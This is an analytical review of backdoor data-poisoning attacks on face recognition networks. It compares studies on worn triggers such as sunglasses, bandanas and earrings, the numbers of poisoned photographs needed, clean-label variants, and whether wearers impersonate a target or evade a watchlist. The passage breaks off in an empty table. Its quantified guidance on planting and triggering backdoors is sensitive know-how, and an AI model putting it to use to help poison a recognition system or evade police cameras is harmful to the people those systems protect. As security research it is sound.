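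Unlike the attack in Chicago, theirs involves a single wearer. The researchers picked one volunteer as the wearer and another person as the target, and aimed to make the model name the target whenever that volunteer put on the object. They used a ResNet50 already trained on faces, and either retrained only its final layer or fine-tuned all of it.

The attack used mislabelled photographs of the wearer in the real object, 30 for the sunglasses and 26 for the beard, and succeeded in 99% to 100% of photographs under both kinds of training. Clean accuracy dropped by less than two points. The poisoned photographs made up less than 0.3% of the training set but about a tenth of the pictures under the target's name. The fake beard is therefore a second object, after sunglasses, that has worked at a very low injection rate.

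Dao and colleagues measured success on all the photographs of the wearer in the object, including those used for poisoning. Including them cannot explain the high success rate, because they were at most about a fifth of the total and nearly all the others succeeded too. A bigger limitation is that the study used only one pair of people for each object. The three repetitions measure how much the result varies when the same network is retrained, but not how much it would vary with a different wearer. A network could also have learned to respond to sunglasses only when this particular person wears them.

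In another version of the test, the researchers used software to paste a picture of the object onto the wearer's photographs, and then tested the model on the real object:

| Poisoned photographs | Training | Sunglasses | Fake beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object | final layer only | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Real object | whole network | 99.5% | 100% |
| Pasted object | final layer only | 72.7% | 85.7% |
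| Pasted object | whole network | 17.3% | 59.5% |

Pasted objects had worked much better in the Chicago study, but there the poisoned photographs could make up a far larger share of the training set. Dao and colleagues suggest that a network given only a few poisoned photographs memorises them instead of learning to respond to the object in other conditions. Whatever the reason, a good result with a pasted object does not guarantee that the real one will work.

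The least suspicious method is to add photographs of the target wearing the object, since their labels are correct, but this never worked in tests with the sunglasses or the beard. The network can already predict the label from the target's face, so it does not need to learn anything from the glasses. At the staff entrance, photographs of the senior employee in the sunglasses would not create a backdoor by themselves.

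The paper mainly proposes a clean-label attack in which the object does not appear in the training photographs. The attacker takes a tenth of the target's pictures and changes each colour value by no more than 16 steps out of 255. A program chooses the changes so that training on these pictures alters the network roughly as mislabelled photographs of the wearer in the sunglasses would. Two of the three ways of calculating the changes gave success rates of 95% to 100% with real sunglasses and the real beard, and the third gave 66% to 100%.

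This attack needs more knowledge than dirty-label poisoning. The attacker must know the design of the company's network and be able to alter photographs already in the training set. In the researchers' tests on animal pictures, changes calculated for one design almost never worked on another, unless they were calculated using several designs together.

The evidence on the other five objects is more limited. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the paper, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested all seven on real wearers, but with this clean-label method and only two pairs of wearer and target. Their results for the hat, headband and mask therefore cannot be compared with the Chicago table, where the attacker mislabels photographs of everyone on the list.

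### Hats, masks and moustaches added by software

Experiments on a wider range of accessories have mostly added them to existing photographs. Raj and colleagues ran the largest set, using 50 sunglasses, bow ties, fake moustaches, hats and masks in several colours and shapes, and trained a separate backdoored model for each object. On average, the attack succeeded on 99% of trigger photographs and clean accuracy was 98%. Their paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025, but the experiments are older, because *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) cites it as a 2021 conference paper.

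The researchers pasted all 50 objects onto faces from YouTube videos for both training and testing, so nobody wore them and the trigger looked almost the same every time. They trained the same small DeepID network that Chen and colleagues had used for their drawn glasses. Pasted sunglasses did badly against real ones in Hanoi, so 99% is an upper limit on what a real hat or moustache might achieve, and the true figure could be far lower. The bow ties are unlikely to have done badly, since the average over 50 models was 99%, even though the Chicago results would lead one to expect a trigger below the chin to fail. Real bow ties have not been tested.

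Raj and colleagues also trained ten models that respond only to two objects together, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie. With only one, the model should name the person correctly. This would suit an attacker worried that someone else might wear the same hat. The researchers again tested this only with pasted objects.

*Color Matters* (2026) tests the effect of the object's colour, which the studies with real wearers have not tested separately. It does so in federated learning, where several parties train one model together without pooling their data. The researchers used a text-guided image-editing model to add a black or white mask, or black or white sunglasses, to photographs of celebrities. They made all four versions from the same photographs and discarded those with obvious flaws, so little except the object and its colour changed within each comparison.

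They found that colour affected success, but the backdoor switched a hair-colour label between black and blond, not the person's identity. A black object may well interact with a hair-colour label in a way that it would not with a name. The same comparison would be easy to run on real people with two pairs of sunglasses that differ only in colour.

None of these experiments used a scarf as the trigger. Wenger and colleagues give a scarf and earrings as examples of what an attacker might wear, but earrings were their worst trigger. They photographed volunteers in scarves only to test whether scarves would set off a backdoor meant for a different object.

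## Why does the position on the face matter?

Earrings were the only object in the Chicago study with less than 90% attack success on all three networks, and on DenseNet the earring backdoor also ruined the recognition of ordinary faces. Wenger and colleagues considered the object's size, appearance and location as possible causes. They concluded that location determines whether a trigger works, and that triggers fail when they are not on the face. Their experiments show that position matters a great deal, but some off-face triggers activated the backdoor nearly every time. Those models failed because they could no longer recognise people who weren't wearing a trigger.

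### Size and appearance

Size is an unlikely reason, since the tattoos are about as small and worked well.

The earrings' appearance is also unlikely to explain why they work poorly as triggers. In an early version of *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested three clip-on designs: black, yellow and sparkly. To rule out a quirk of their main network, they repeated the test on other pretrained networks, using two network designs and three large collections of faces. For the black, yellow and sparkly earrings respectively, clean accuracy averaged 72%, 83% and 72% across these networks, and attack success averaged 77%, 70% and 72%. Sunglasses reached 99% clean accuracy and 93% attack success in the same test. Too little training was not the problem either, at least on the main network, where the researchers trained the earring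 models for 500 passes over the photographs and the models for every other object for 150.

Small objects on the face did not always do much better, though. Coloured dots lowered clean accuracy to 82%, about the same as with the yellow earrings, and a white sticker had an attack success rate of 77%.

### Class activation maps

To find out which parts of a photograph the models relied on, the researchers used class activation maps. Most face recognition networks process an image with filters, small grids of numbers that slide across the picture and respond wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as the corner of an eye. Each filter in the last layer of this kind produces a rough map of the picture, with high values where its pattern is strong. A class activation map combines all of these into one heat map for a particular name. For the name *c*, the heat at row *i* and column *j* is

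$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,f_k(i,j)$$

where *f*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the response of filter *k* at that point and *w* is the weight that the network gives this filter when it scores the name. The average heat over the whole picture gives the name's score. If a pattern near the eyes has a weight of 2 and one near the ears has a weight of 0.1, equally strong responses make the eyes twenty times hotter than the ears.

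The original class activation mapping (CAM) method requires changes to the network that severely reduce its accuracy, as Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a comparison of backdoor triggers in general image classifiers. A later variant, Grad-CAM, leaves the network unchanged and weights each filter by how much the score would change if that filter's responses changed.

Wenger and colleagues drew heat maps for a model with an earring backdoor. The hot regions lay on the face whether or not the person wore earrings, and other models, including some with no backdoor, gave similar maps. The researchers infer that objects off the face are unlikely to affect the result.

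That inference goes too far. The earring models classified 58% to 86% of earring photographs as the target, compared with 10% for an untampered model, so something in those photographs did affect them. The maps are also coarse. VGG16's last filter layer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell stands for a block 16 pixels wide but responds to a much larger area around it, so a response to an earring could appear as heat on the cheek.

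### Moving one earring around the photograph

The researchers then used editing software to place a black earring at different angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position, they trained three models, each with a different target, and tested them with the earring in the same position. Attack success fell as the earring moved away from the centre. Because the earring was the same throughout, its size and appearance can't explain the fall. This is the study's clearest evidence that location matters, although it covers only attack success, not clean accuracy.

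The experiment does not show what happens when a trigger moves after training, because the researchers trained new models for every position. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) tests that case with a digital trigger that stayed in one corner of the training images and moved only in the test images. The attack success rate was sensitive to the new position. A backdoor trained on sunglasses worn over the eyes might therefore not activate when the same pair is pushed up into the hair.

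### Sunglasses and a bandana on the neck

To find out whether good triggers also fail off the face, Wenger and colleagues moved the sunglasses and the bandana to the neck. Conversely, they used software to put the earring in the middle of the face. They do not say whether volunteers wore the sunglasses and bandana on the neck or software moved those too. They trained new models for each placement. The off-face figures for earrings are for their usual place.

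| Object | Network | On face: attack success | On face: clean accuracy | Off face: attack success | Off face: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 93% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
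| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

An earring in the middle of the face set off the backdoor in 98% to 100% of photographs, so the object itself can work as a trigger. By Chen and colleagues' standard for a working trigger, six of the nine on-face combinations work and none of the off-face ones do.

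Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers off the face perform poorly whatever the object, but the poor performance does not always show up in attack success. On DenseNet, sunglasses on the neck set off the backdoor every time, five points better than sunglasses over the eyes, and the bandana lost only three points when moved off the face. Clean accuracy fell much more, from 98% to 82% for the sunglasses and from 94% to 64% for the bandana. The bandana on ResNet50 shows much the same pattern. Only VGG16 fits their conclusion on attack success alone, with the three objects losing 18 to 30 points of attack success and no more than ten points of clean accuracy.

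Averaging the two percentages is a crude way to count both kinds of failure. When the object is moved off the face, the average drops by 14 to 25 points in eight of the nine comparisons, and by between five and six points in the ninth, the sunglasses on DenseNet. So the researchers are right that off-face triggers perform worse, although the drop is not always in the same percentage.

The earring result on ResNet50 doesn't fit this pattern well. Moving the earring to the middle of the face raised attack success from 58% to 98%, but clean accuracy stayed poor, slipping from 88% to 85%. The stickers and tattoos had the same effect on that network. A central position makes a small object easy for the network to detect, but evidently it does not prevent the loss of clean accuracy.

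A model can also reach a high attack success rate by labeling too many photographs as the target, even without the object. The DenseNet model with the bandana on the neck got 36% of ordinary photographs wrong. About 10% of the photographs really do show the target, so even if every mistake was a false match to the target, the model would label at most 46% of ordinary photographs as the target. With the bandana on the neck, it did so for 95%. The same calculation for all nine off-face combinations leaves a gap of 36 to 72 percentage points between the two rates. These networks clearly responded to something in the off-face photographs, probably the object, but they were bad at distinguishing photographs with the object from photographs without it.

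None of this helps an attacker, because a company would quickly notice a camera that misidentified a third of its workforce.

Wenger and colleagues interpret the failure of off-face objects differently in the two versions of their study. In the 2020 version, they count it among the reasons physical backdoors are much harder to use than earlier work had implied. In the final version, they call it a constraint that still leaves the attacker plenty of objects. The later view is more convincing, because sunglasses and bandanas both work and the 2020 version itself rates them as inconspicuous. The attacker does lose the earring, which a guard would be less likely to ask someone to take off than sunglasses or a bandana.

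### Why ordinary faces get the wrong name

An object the network barely uses can still make it worse at recognizing people who aren't wearing it. According to Wenger and colleagues, an earring gives the network too weak a signal, so the network also learns to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target's name, and those features appear in ordinary photographs too.

Wenger and colleagues plotted the wrong names that five backdoored models, each with a different target, gave to each volunteer's photographs without the trigger. Most of the wrong names were the target's. They take this as support for their explanation, and it does rule out a general loss of accuracy, which would have spread the mistakes over all ten names.

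The explanation needs refining, because a network that learned only who was in each picture would not make these mistakes. At an injection rate of 0.25, each volunteer has about 43 clean photographs under their own name and about 14 poisoned ones under the target's. If the network could not tell the two groups apart, the cross-entropy loss would be lowest when it gave the volunteer's own name a probability of 75% and the target's name 25%. The correct name would always come first, so clean accuracy would stay at 100%. The mistakes must therefore come from details that vary between photographs of one person, such as expression, head angle or shadow, which the network has memorised from the poisoned photographs.

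The same calculation suggests that the reported accuracy may understate the harm. A system with Chen and colleagues' acceptance threshold of 0.85 would turn away an employee whom it recognised with only 75% confidence.

Uneven training data could also explain the plots. With 143 poisoned photographs added, the target's name covers about 186 of the 571 training photographs, roughly a third, while every other name has about 43. Networks trained on such uneven sets tend to favour the most common name when they are unsure. The imbalance does no harm when the trigger is a pair of sunglasses over the eyes, but there the network can associate the extra photographs with the lenses. Wenger and colleagues do not report a simple control, which would be to add 143 mislabelled photographs of volunteers wearing nothing unusual and measure how far clean accuracy falls.

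Under either explanation, the same confusion could cause missed triggers in one network and false alarms in another. VGG16 mostly missed triggers, and DenseNet mostly raised false alarms. The networks' very different learning rates may have contributed to this difference.

### What else changes with position

Sunglasses hanging at the neck, unlike sunglasses over the eyes, leave the whole face visible. The network then has all the features it normally uses to identify the wearer, so the trigger has to outweigh stronger evidence for the correct identity. The neck experiment cannot show how much of the attack's drop in success came from this and how much came from the network giving little weight to the area outside the face.

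A trigger can work without hiding the eyes. The tattoos and stickers leave them visible, and the smile that Sarkar and colleagues used covers nothing, although it changes the shape of much of the face. Xue and colleagues used a real pair of black-framed glasses as a trigger, and the attack succeeded in 96% of photographs taken under easy conditions, the same rate as for a black triangle stuck to the face. Covering the eyes may still help, because sunglasses were the only object in the Chicago experiments that left clean accuracy almost unchanged on every network. Covering a larger area may also help, as the trouble with faint black frames suggested. Sunglasses do both, so the result for them can't separate the two effects.

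Xue and colleagues also tested position directly by sticking a six-centimetre black square to the forehead and then to the chin, and training VGG-Face with poisoned photographs for each position. "Easy" conditions here mean facing the camera normally, and "difficult" ones include a range of angles, distances and lighting.

| Conditions | Random changes to poisoned images in training | Forehead | Chin |
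|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | no | 91% | 87% |
| Easy | yes | 99% | 97% |
| Difficult | no | 5% | 10% |
| Difficult | yes | 78% | 75% |

Each figure is an average over five targets, with 20 test photographs for each setting, so one photograph changes the result for a single target by five percentage points. The forehead and chin results differ by no more than that, so the exact position of a big, plain object on the face seems to matter little. But the square covers a large part of any face, and both positions are on the face. The researchers also cropped the training faces and did not report clean accuracy separately for the two positions, so their test cannot explain the earring results.

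Cropping could matter a lot because recognition systems usually cut the face out of the camera's picture first, and how tightly they crop determines whether an earlobe or a collar reaches the network. Wenger and colleagues describe their photographs as mostly straight-on headshots, which leave some room around the face. If a company's software cropped more tightly, a bandana on the neck would disappear from both the poisoned photographs and the camera's picture. The poisoned photographs would then be ordinary faces with the wrong name, which could lower clean accuracy without creating a backdoor.

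Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in Chicago. The researchers added rotated and shifted copies to their training set, which could have pushed an object near the edge partly out of the frame. Hair or a turned head can also hide an earring. Off-face triggers may therefore have been weaker partly because they were barely visible in some photographs.

The network's earlier training may also be a cause. The layers that Wenger and colleagues left unchanged had learned to tell people apart and may have kept little information about necks and ears. The failure would then be a property of face networks, and results from other kinds of images support this explanation. Abad and colleagues varied the position of a small square patch on its own, placing it in the middle or in one of the corners of images from three collections. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images.

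Abad and colleagues tested trigger patches on three image collections. On handwritten digits and on small pictures of animals and vehicles, patches with sides of 4% or 6% of the image worked better in the corners than in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object. At 8%, position made almost no difference. The results reversed on *TinyImageNet*, which has 200 kinds of object. Patches in the middle worked there, and most patches in the corners had a success rate of about 0%. The researchers conclude that no position is best everywhere and that the best one depends on the data and on how the networks learn from it.

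They also found that the number of retrained layers can decide whether a backdoor works. When they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network, attack success was close to zero, but it began to rise once they also retrained the other layers in the final part of the network. A company that retrained more of its face recognition network might therefore be more exposed to triggers on the ear or neck than the Chicago results suggest. Results from Raj and colleagues also suggest this, since their bow ties apparently worked below the chin, though only as pictures pasted onto faces.

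An experiment with real objects could separate most of these causes. The same volunteers would have to wear the same pair of glasses over the eyes, pushed up onto the forehead and hung from the collar, with both dark and clear lenses. The researchers would also have to keep the crop fixed, check that the glasses are visible in every poisoned photograph, and report clean accuracy and attack success for each position.

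## How many poisoned photographs does it take?

Published figures run from about 0.01% to 25% of the training set. For a company with 4,000 employee photographs, that would mean adding anywhere from less than one picture to more than 1,300. Much of the gap arises because researchers added similar numbers of photographs to collections of very different sizes. For a large object such as sunglasses, a few dozen to 150 photographs have usually been enough, though the number depends on how the network is trained and how hard the test is.

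### Similar counts, very different percentages

Chen and colleagues added 57 poisoned images to a collection of about 600,000. Xue and colleagues added 50 to a training set of 10,000. Wenger and colleagues, using 428 clean photographs, report that their attacks worked at poisoning rates of 15% to 25%. A rate of 15% means about 76 poisoned photographs (428 × 0.15/0.85), and a rate of 25% means about 143.

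The last two columns below are calculated from the numbers in the papers. The final column assumes that the target identity had an average number of clean photographs.

| Study | People | Clean photographs | Poisoned photographs | Share of the training set | Share of the target's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,283 | about 600,000 | 57 | 0.01% | 11% |
| Xue and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 33% |
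| Wenger and colleagues, lower rate | 10 | 428 | 76 | 15% | 64% |
| Wenger and colleagues, higher rate | 10 | 428 | 143 | 25% | 77% |

The poisoned share of the training set varies about 2,600-fold across the studies, but the number of poisoned photographs varies less than threefold. Applying one study's percentage to another's training set gives absurd results. Poisoning 25% of the YouTube collection would take 200,000 mislabelled images, and 0.01% of the Chicago set would be a twenty-fifth of one photograph.

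The training procedure helps explain why the number of poisoned photographs predicts an attack's success across datasets of different sizes better than the percentage does. If the network sees every photograph once in each pass, 50 poisoned photographs adjust its parameters 50 times per pass, whether there are 400 clean photographs or 10,000. Clean photographs work against the link between the sunglasses and the target's name only if they show people wearing something similar, and most don't.

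The target's own folder tells a different story from either number. Suppose *K* people have equal numbers of clean photographs and the injection rate is *r*. The poisoned share of the target's photographs is then

$$s=\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

With ten people and an injection rate of 0.25, poisoned images make up 2.5/3.25, or 77%, of the target person's folder. With 100 people and 50 poisoned images added to 10,000 clean ones, they make up 33%. At the same injection rate, they make up a much larger share of the folder when there are more people, because each person has a smaller share of the clean photographs.

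Some researchers use this share as their poison rate. Dao and colleagues define theirs as a percentage of the target's photographs and warn that earlier work may have used a percentage of the whole training set. If each person had the same number of photographs, their "10%" would be 1% of a collection of ten people and 0.1% of a collection of a hundred.

The poisoned share of the target's folder matters most to anyone checking the data. A reviewer who opened five random pictures from that folder would have about a 56% chance of seeing no poisoned ones if the share were 11%, 13% if it were 33% and less than 0.1% if it were 77%. At the staff entrance, where each employee has 40 photographs of their own, fifty mislabelled ones would make up only 1.2% of the training set but 56% of the senior employee's folder.

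### Why the count does not settle the matter

None of the counts in the table is a measured minimum. Fifty-seven was the smallest of the five amounts that Chen and colleagues tried with drawn glasses, so a smaller number might have worked nearly as well. In the 2020 version of their study, Wenger and colleagues say they deliberately gave the attacker ideal training conditions and adjusted the amount of poisoned data to get the best results across all their objects. A rate chosen to work for earrings too is probably higher than sunglasses need.

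Raj and colleagues used far more. They made 500 poisoned images for each of their 50 pasted accessories and added them to the same YouTube collection. Each set of 500 made up about 0.09% of the training set and 52% of an average target's folder. Even the least effective accessory reached 87% success. They had no reason to look for the smallest number that would work, because they wanted backdoored models for testing a detection method.

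Raj and colleagues used much heavier poisoning for their backdoors that respond only to two objects together. Each batch of 32 training images held 12 clean images, 10 with both objects and 10 with only one of them, so almost a third of each batch was mislabelled. The success rate was nearly 100% with both objects and 1.2% with one. An insider who can only add photographs doesn't control what goes into a batch. To give the network the same mixture, they would have to add about 490,000 images with both objects and another 490,000 with only one to the roughly 587,000 clean images. A smaller share of poisoned images might also work, but Raj and colleagues don't report results for one.

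The studies also trained their networks differently. Chen and colleagues trained all nine layers of DeepID from scratch on the poisoned set, while Xue and colleagues retrained the last three layers of a 16-layer network and Wenger and colleagues retrained the last two. Each poisoned photograph may have more effect when training changes every layer, and the earlier comparison with VGG-Face suggests this for drawn glasses.

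The comparison also depends on how often each study repeated its poisoned images during training. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in every pass, so they trained the network on an average target's poisoned images roughly 4,400 times in total. Xue and colleagues made 30 passes over their data, so they used their 50 images about 1,500 times in total.

Because training draws the same number of images per person, the choice of target also matters. Chen and colleagues kept people with as few as 100 images, while others had thousands. If the attacker adds 57 images to a folder of 100, about 33 of the 90 images drawn in each pass will be poisoned. If the folder holds 2,000, only two or three will be. Chen and colleagues picked their targets at random, but a real attacker could choose someone with few photographs. The backdoor would then be easier to train, but a reviewer would be more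 likely to notice the poisoned images.

Finally, the two numbers are not directly comparable because the studies used different tests. The 57 images were enough for drawn glasses that looked the same in training and testing, while the 143 were enough for real objects on faces the network had already learned.

Five poisoned images were enough for Chen and colleagues' single-photograph attack, but that doesn't show how many a worn trigger needs either. The model had to recognise only noisy copies of the same photograph, rather than other people wearing the glasses.

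### More photographs or more varied ones

Xue and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate changes with the number of poisoned photographs. They stuck a black square on the attacker's face, used a single target, and trained models with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 poisoned photographs. In easy conditions, the success rate reached 100% at 50 photographs. Randomly changing the size, angle and brightness of the poisoned photographs during training made little difference.

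In difficult conditions, the random changes made a very large difference. With 50 images, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with the changes (18 of 20 test photographs) and 15% of the time without them (3 of 20), a gap too wide to put down to chance. Without the changes, the success rate stayed low even with more images.

The same thing happened with real black-framed glasses. At an injection rate of 0.5%, the glasses triggered the backdoor in 79% of the difficult photographs with the random changes and in 9% without them. An attacker with 50 photographs, all taken from the front in the same light, should therefore gain more from varying the angle and lighting than from adding another 50 of the same kind.

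### Success at higher injection rates

In the Chicago study by Wenger and colleagues, attack success on VGG16 rises with the injection rate for six of the objects: the sunglasses, the bandana, the dot stickers, both tattoos and the white tape. All six reach at least 98% by a rate of 0.25, so doubling the number of poisoned photographs from there can add at most two percentage points.

The earring behaves differently. On VGG16, a poisoning rate of 0.25 (about 143 photographs) gave 69% attack success and 92% clean accuracy. Raising the rate to 0.4 (about 285 photographs) increased attack success to 80% but reduced clean accuracy to 75%. At the higher rate, poisoned photographs made up 87% of the target's folder, and nearly half of the whole training set was labeled as the target.

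As with the earring on DenseNet, some of the extra success may only reflect a model that predicts the target too often. More poisoning cannot make a trigger effective if the network barely uses it, and it would leave the attacker with a camera that misidentifies one employee in four.

The results for the sunglasses and the earring suggest that if a moderate number of poisoned photographs does not work, the attacker has probably chosen the wrong object. This is less certain for the objects in between. At a poisoning rate of 0.25, the stickers and tattoos lowered clean accuracy on DenseNet and ResNet50, and a lower rate might have done less damage while still setting off the backdoor.

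A small experiment with objects instead of faces gives a lower figure for a real trigger. Wenger and colleagues trained a network to recognise nine kinds of object, such as backpacks and coffee mugs, with 120 clean pictures of each. The trigger was a yellow smiley sticker on the real object. Attack success and clean accuracy both settled at around 90% once the injection rate passed 0.05. That rate corresponds to 45 to 57 poisoned photographs, depending on how many clean pictures they kept for testing, or 32% of the target category's pictures. The count and the share are both close to those of Xue and colleagues, though Wenger and colleagues call their own result limited in scale and diversity.

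### The same dose on different people

How many photographs an attacker needs also depends on who wears the object and who the system is meant to mistake the wearer for. The clearest evidence comes from the 2024 version of the Hanoi study, where Dao and colleagues tested five random pairs of wearer and target with real sunglasses. The attacker altered 5% or 10% of the target's correctly labelled photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The rates below are for the most effective of the three methods they used to calculate the changes.

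| Pair | 5% of photographs, up to 8 steps | 10% of photographs, up to 8 steps | 5% of photographs, up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Second | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Third | 16% | 49% | 96% |
| Fourth | 7% | 22% | 98% |
| Fifth | 23% | 51% | 96% |

With 10% of the photographs altered and the smaller changes, success ranged from 0% to 98% across pairs, so a study with one pair could have reported either number. Doubling the number of altered photographs raised success for three of the pairs, but doubling the permitted change raised it much more, from 0% to 85% for the second pair. This attack hides the sunglasses in the colour changes, so stronger changes put more of the signal in each picture. The finding doesn't apply directly to dirty-label poisoning, where the sunglasses are visible, but it is consistent with the trouble Chen and colleagues had with faint black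 frames.

The first pair also gave an odd result in a simpler test, in which Dao and colleagues added photographs of the target wearing the sunglasses, under the target's own name. This did nothing for four of the pairs. For the first, the success rate was 35% when these photographs made up 5% of the target's folder and 82% when they made up 10%. With none added, the model still identified the wearer as the target in 26% of the photographs of the wearer in sunglasses. The researchers suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses in shape and texture. When they removed the training photographs with the strongest resemblance, the success rate fell sharply.

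So there is an exception to the later finding from Hanoi that correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the object never create a backdoor. If an attacker picks a target who wears thick dark frames, the company's own photographs may help create the backdoor. Five pairs with one clear exception are too few to show how common such targets are.

### Attackers who control only part of the data

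The rates of 15% to 25% assume that the attacker can photograph everyone on the list wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a test with 65 public figures, whose photographs the attacker could not alter. This attacker resembles a crowdworker who supplies part of a company's data, a quarter of it poisoned. The researchers trained five models per object, each with a different public figure as the target.

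In the comparison of objects, only the dot stickers (85%) and the white tape (68%) had attack success rates well below 100%. The sunglasses reached 100% and the bandana 98%. The stickers' success rate also varied between targets, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Clean accuracy was 96% for the tape and at least 99% for the others. None of the volunteers was the target, so these success rates do not include the 10% that weak triggers got automatically in the main experiment.

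The attacker's contribution hardly changed from the main experiment, which makes the two results useful to compare. If it again consisted of 428 clean and 143 poisoned photographs, and each public figure had as many photographs as a volunteer, the poisoned ones would be about 4% of the training set instead of 25%. The sunglasses lost nothing, while the tape lost 30 points. A strong trigger seems to need little more than a certain number of poisoned photographs, while a weak one also depends on the rest of the training set.

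They also tried the two strongest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, on much longer lists, using a public collection of 530 people's faces. Both stayed above 95% with up to 500 people on the list. On the same assumptions as before, 143 poisoned photographs would be about 0.7% of such a training set, close to the rate that Xue and colleagues used. However, the researchers retrained the last five layers of VGG16 instead of the last two, which may have made the backdoor easier to learn.

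In both tests, the wearers were still the volunteers, and the network had been trained on photographs of them in those same objects. The results therefore show that a group of ten colleagues could poison the data of a much larger company and pass themselves off as somebody outside the group, but not that one of the other 65 people, or a stranger, could do the same by putting on the sunglasses.

### Pasted photographs in place of real ones

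An attacker could avoid a photography session by pasting the object onto existing pictures. In the Chicago experiments, attacks on models poisoned only with pasted sunglasses or bandanas succeeded about as often with the real objects as with the pasted ones, and this held as the injection rate rose to 0.4. Wenger and colleagues conclude that pasted triggers are a good enough substitute and make the attacker's job much simpler.

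That conclusion looks too general, because pasted sunglasses gave poor results in Hanoi and Chen and colleagues needed real photographs alongside faint drawn ones.

The number of photographs could account for part of the disagreement. A rate of 0.25 in Chicago means about 143 pasted photographs of ten people, nearly five times as many photographs as in Hanoi and ten times as many faces. Pasting takes little effort, so an attacker could make up for worse photographs by adding more, as long as nobody inspects the folder. The Chicago photographs are also mostly straight-on headshots, in which a real pair of sunglasses looks much like a flat picture of one. When pose and light varied more, as with the black square of Xue and colleagues, even real photographs failed unless the training included that variation.

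These conditions suit the insider at the staff entrance fairly well. Employees look straight into the camera, and the insider could paste the glasses onto the clean photographs the company already holds of them all. Pasted photographs help an outsider less. The best evidence for a wearer whose face the network has never seen is still the test on five friends, which relied partly on real photographs.

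## Does the wearer become someone else, or merely go unrecognised?

In the experiments with real glasses, bandanas and stickers, the model identified the wearer as someone else. Researchers counted a success only when the model gave the target's name, which is impersonation. Evasion requires only that the system fail to recognise the wearer, whatever name it gives instead. An impersonation backdoor usually causes evasion too, but the studies of worn triggers do not report evasion separately, and a backdoor meant only to hide people would need a different design.

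### A gate and a watchlist

The gate at the staff entrance opens only for people on the staff list, so an outsider has to be recognised as an employee. Going unrecognised doesn't help them, because the camera doesn't recognise them without the sunglasses either.

Suppose cameras at a railway station compare every passing face with police photographs of 500 wanted people. Most passengers match nobody and walk on. A wanted man hopes to do the same, and he doesn't care whether the system mistakes him for an innocent stranger or finds no match.

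| What the system reports | Outsider at the staff gate | Wanted man at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A listed person other than the wearer | The gate opens | Police stop him under the wrong name |
| No match | The gate stays shut | He walks on |
| The wearer's own name | Impossible, as the outsider is not listed | Police stop him |

The attacker therefore has to choose the target differently in the two places. At the gate, the target must be on the list, but at the station a target on the list would bring officers to the wearer. There, the attacker needs the sunglasses to make the system mistake the wearer for somebody whose photograph the police don't hold.

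A model that picks one name from a fixed list cannot name both the target and the wearer in the same photograph, so every successful impersonation is also a successful evasion. The evasion rate is therefore at least as high as the attack success rate, which is about 53% for the earrings on ResNet50 in Chicago. The evasion rate could be higher, since the models may have identified some of the remaining photographs as a third person.

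This kind of evasion leaves evidence because the backdoor gives every wearer the same name. If five people borrow the sunglasses on one morning, the entrance log will show the senior employee arriving five times without leaving. The senior employee may also be at the gate when a sixth wearer arrives. Police could track a suspect from camera to camera almost as easily under the wrong name as under the right one.

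In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) distinguish anonymity, where the system cannot connect a face with a person's record, from unlinkability, where it cannot tell that two sightings show the same person. An impersonation backdoor can provide anonymity but works against unlinkability, because it makes even different wearers look like one person to the system. A camera may therefore place an innocent target at the scene of a crime, which they would then have to explain. A guilty target could create an alibi by having a friend wear the trigger sunglasses somewhere else.

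Impersonation no longer guarantees evasion if the system reports every listed person whose similarity to the wearer exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the embeddings of the wanted man and the target are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0. If the sunglasses move the man's embedding halfway towards the target's, its similarity to each of the original embeddings is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports both the wanted man and the target.

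### When only one person can use the trigger

The Berkeley and Chicago researchers wanted their backdoors to work for any wearer. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, call these all-to-one attacks. In a one-to-one attack, the model mistakes one chosen person for one chosen victim. The Hanoi experiments attempted this with a single wearer.

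However, training on one wearer doesn't ensure that the trigger works only for that wearer. If all 30 poisoned photographs show the same woman in sunglasses, the network can fit them by learning to respond to the sunglasses, to the woman's face in sunglasses, or to some mixture. To rule out a response to the sunglasses alone, the attacker would have to add photographs of other people in the same sunglasses under their correct names. The network could then fit the whole set only by using the face and the sunglasses together. Raj and colleagues did something similar with their pairs of pasted objects, keeping the correct labels on photographs that contained only one of the two.

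A dishonest employee who wants access to more rooms might prefer a trigger that works for nobody else, because a colleague who buys the same sunglasses would not set it off and expose it. A gang would prefer the all-to-one kind, since the glasses would work for any member.

### How a threshold changes each goal

An acceptance threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. The table uses invented probabilities to show four possible results for an employee in sunglasses, with the threshold of 0.85 from the Berkeley study.

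| Own name | Target's name | All other names | Result without a threshold | Result with a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
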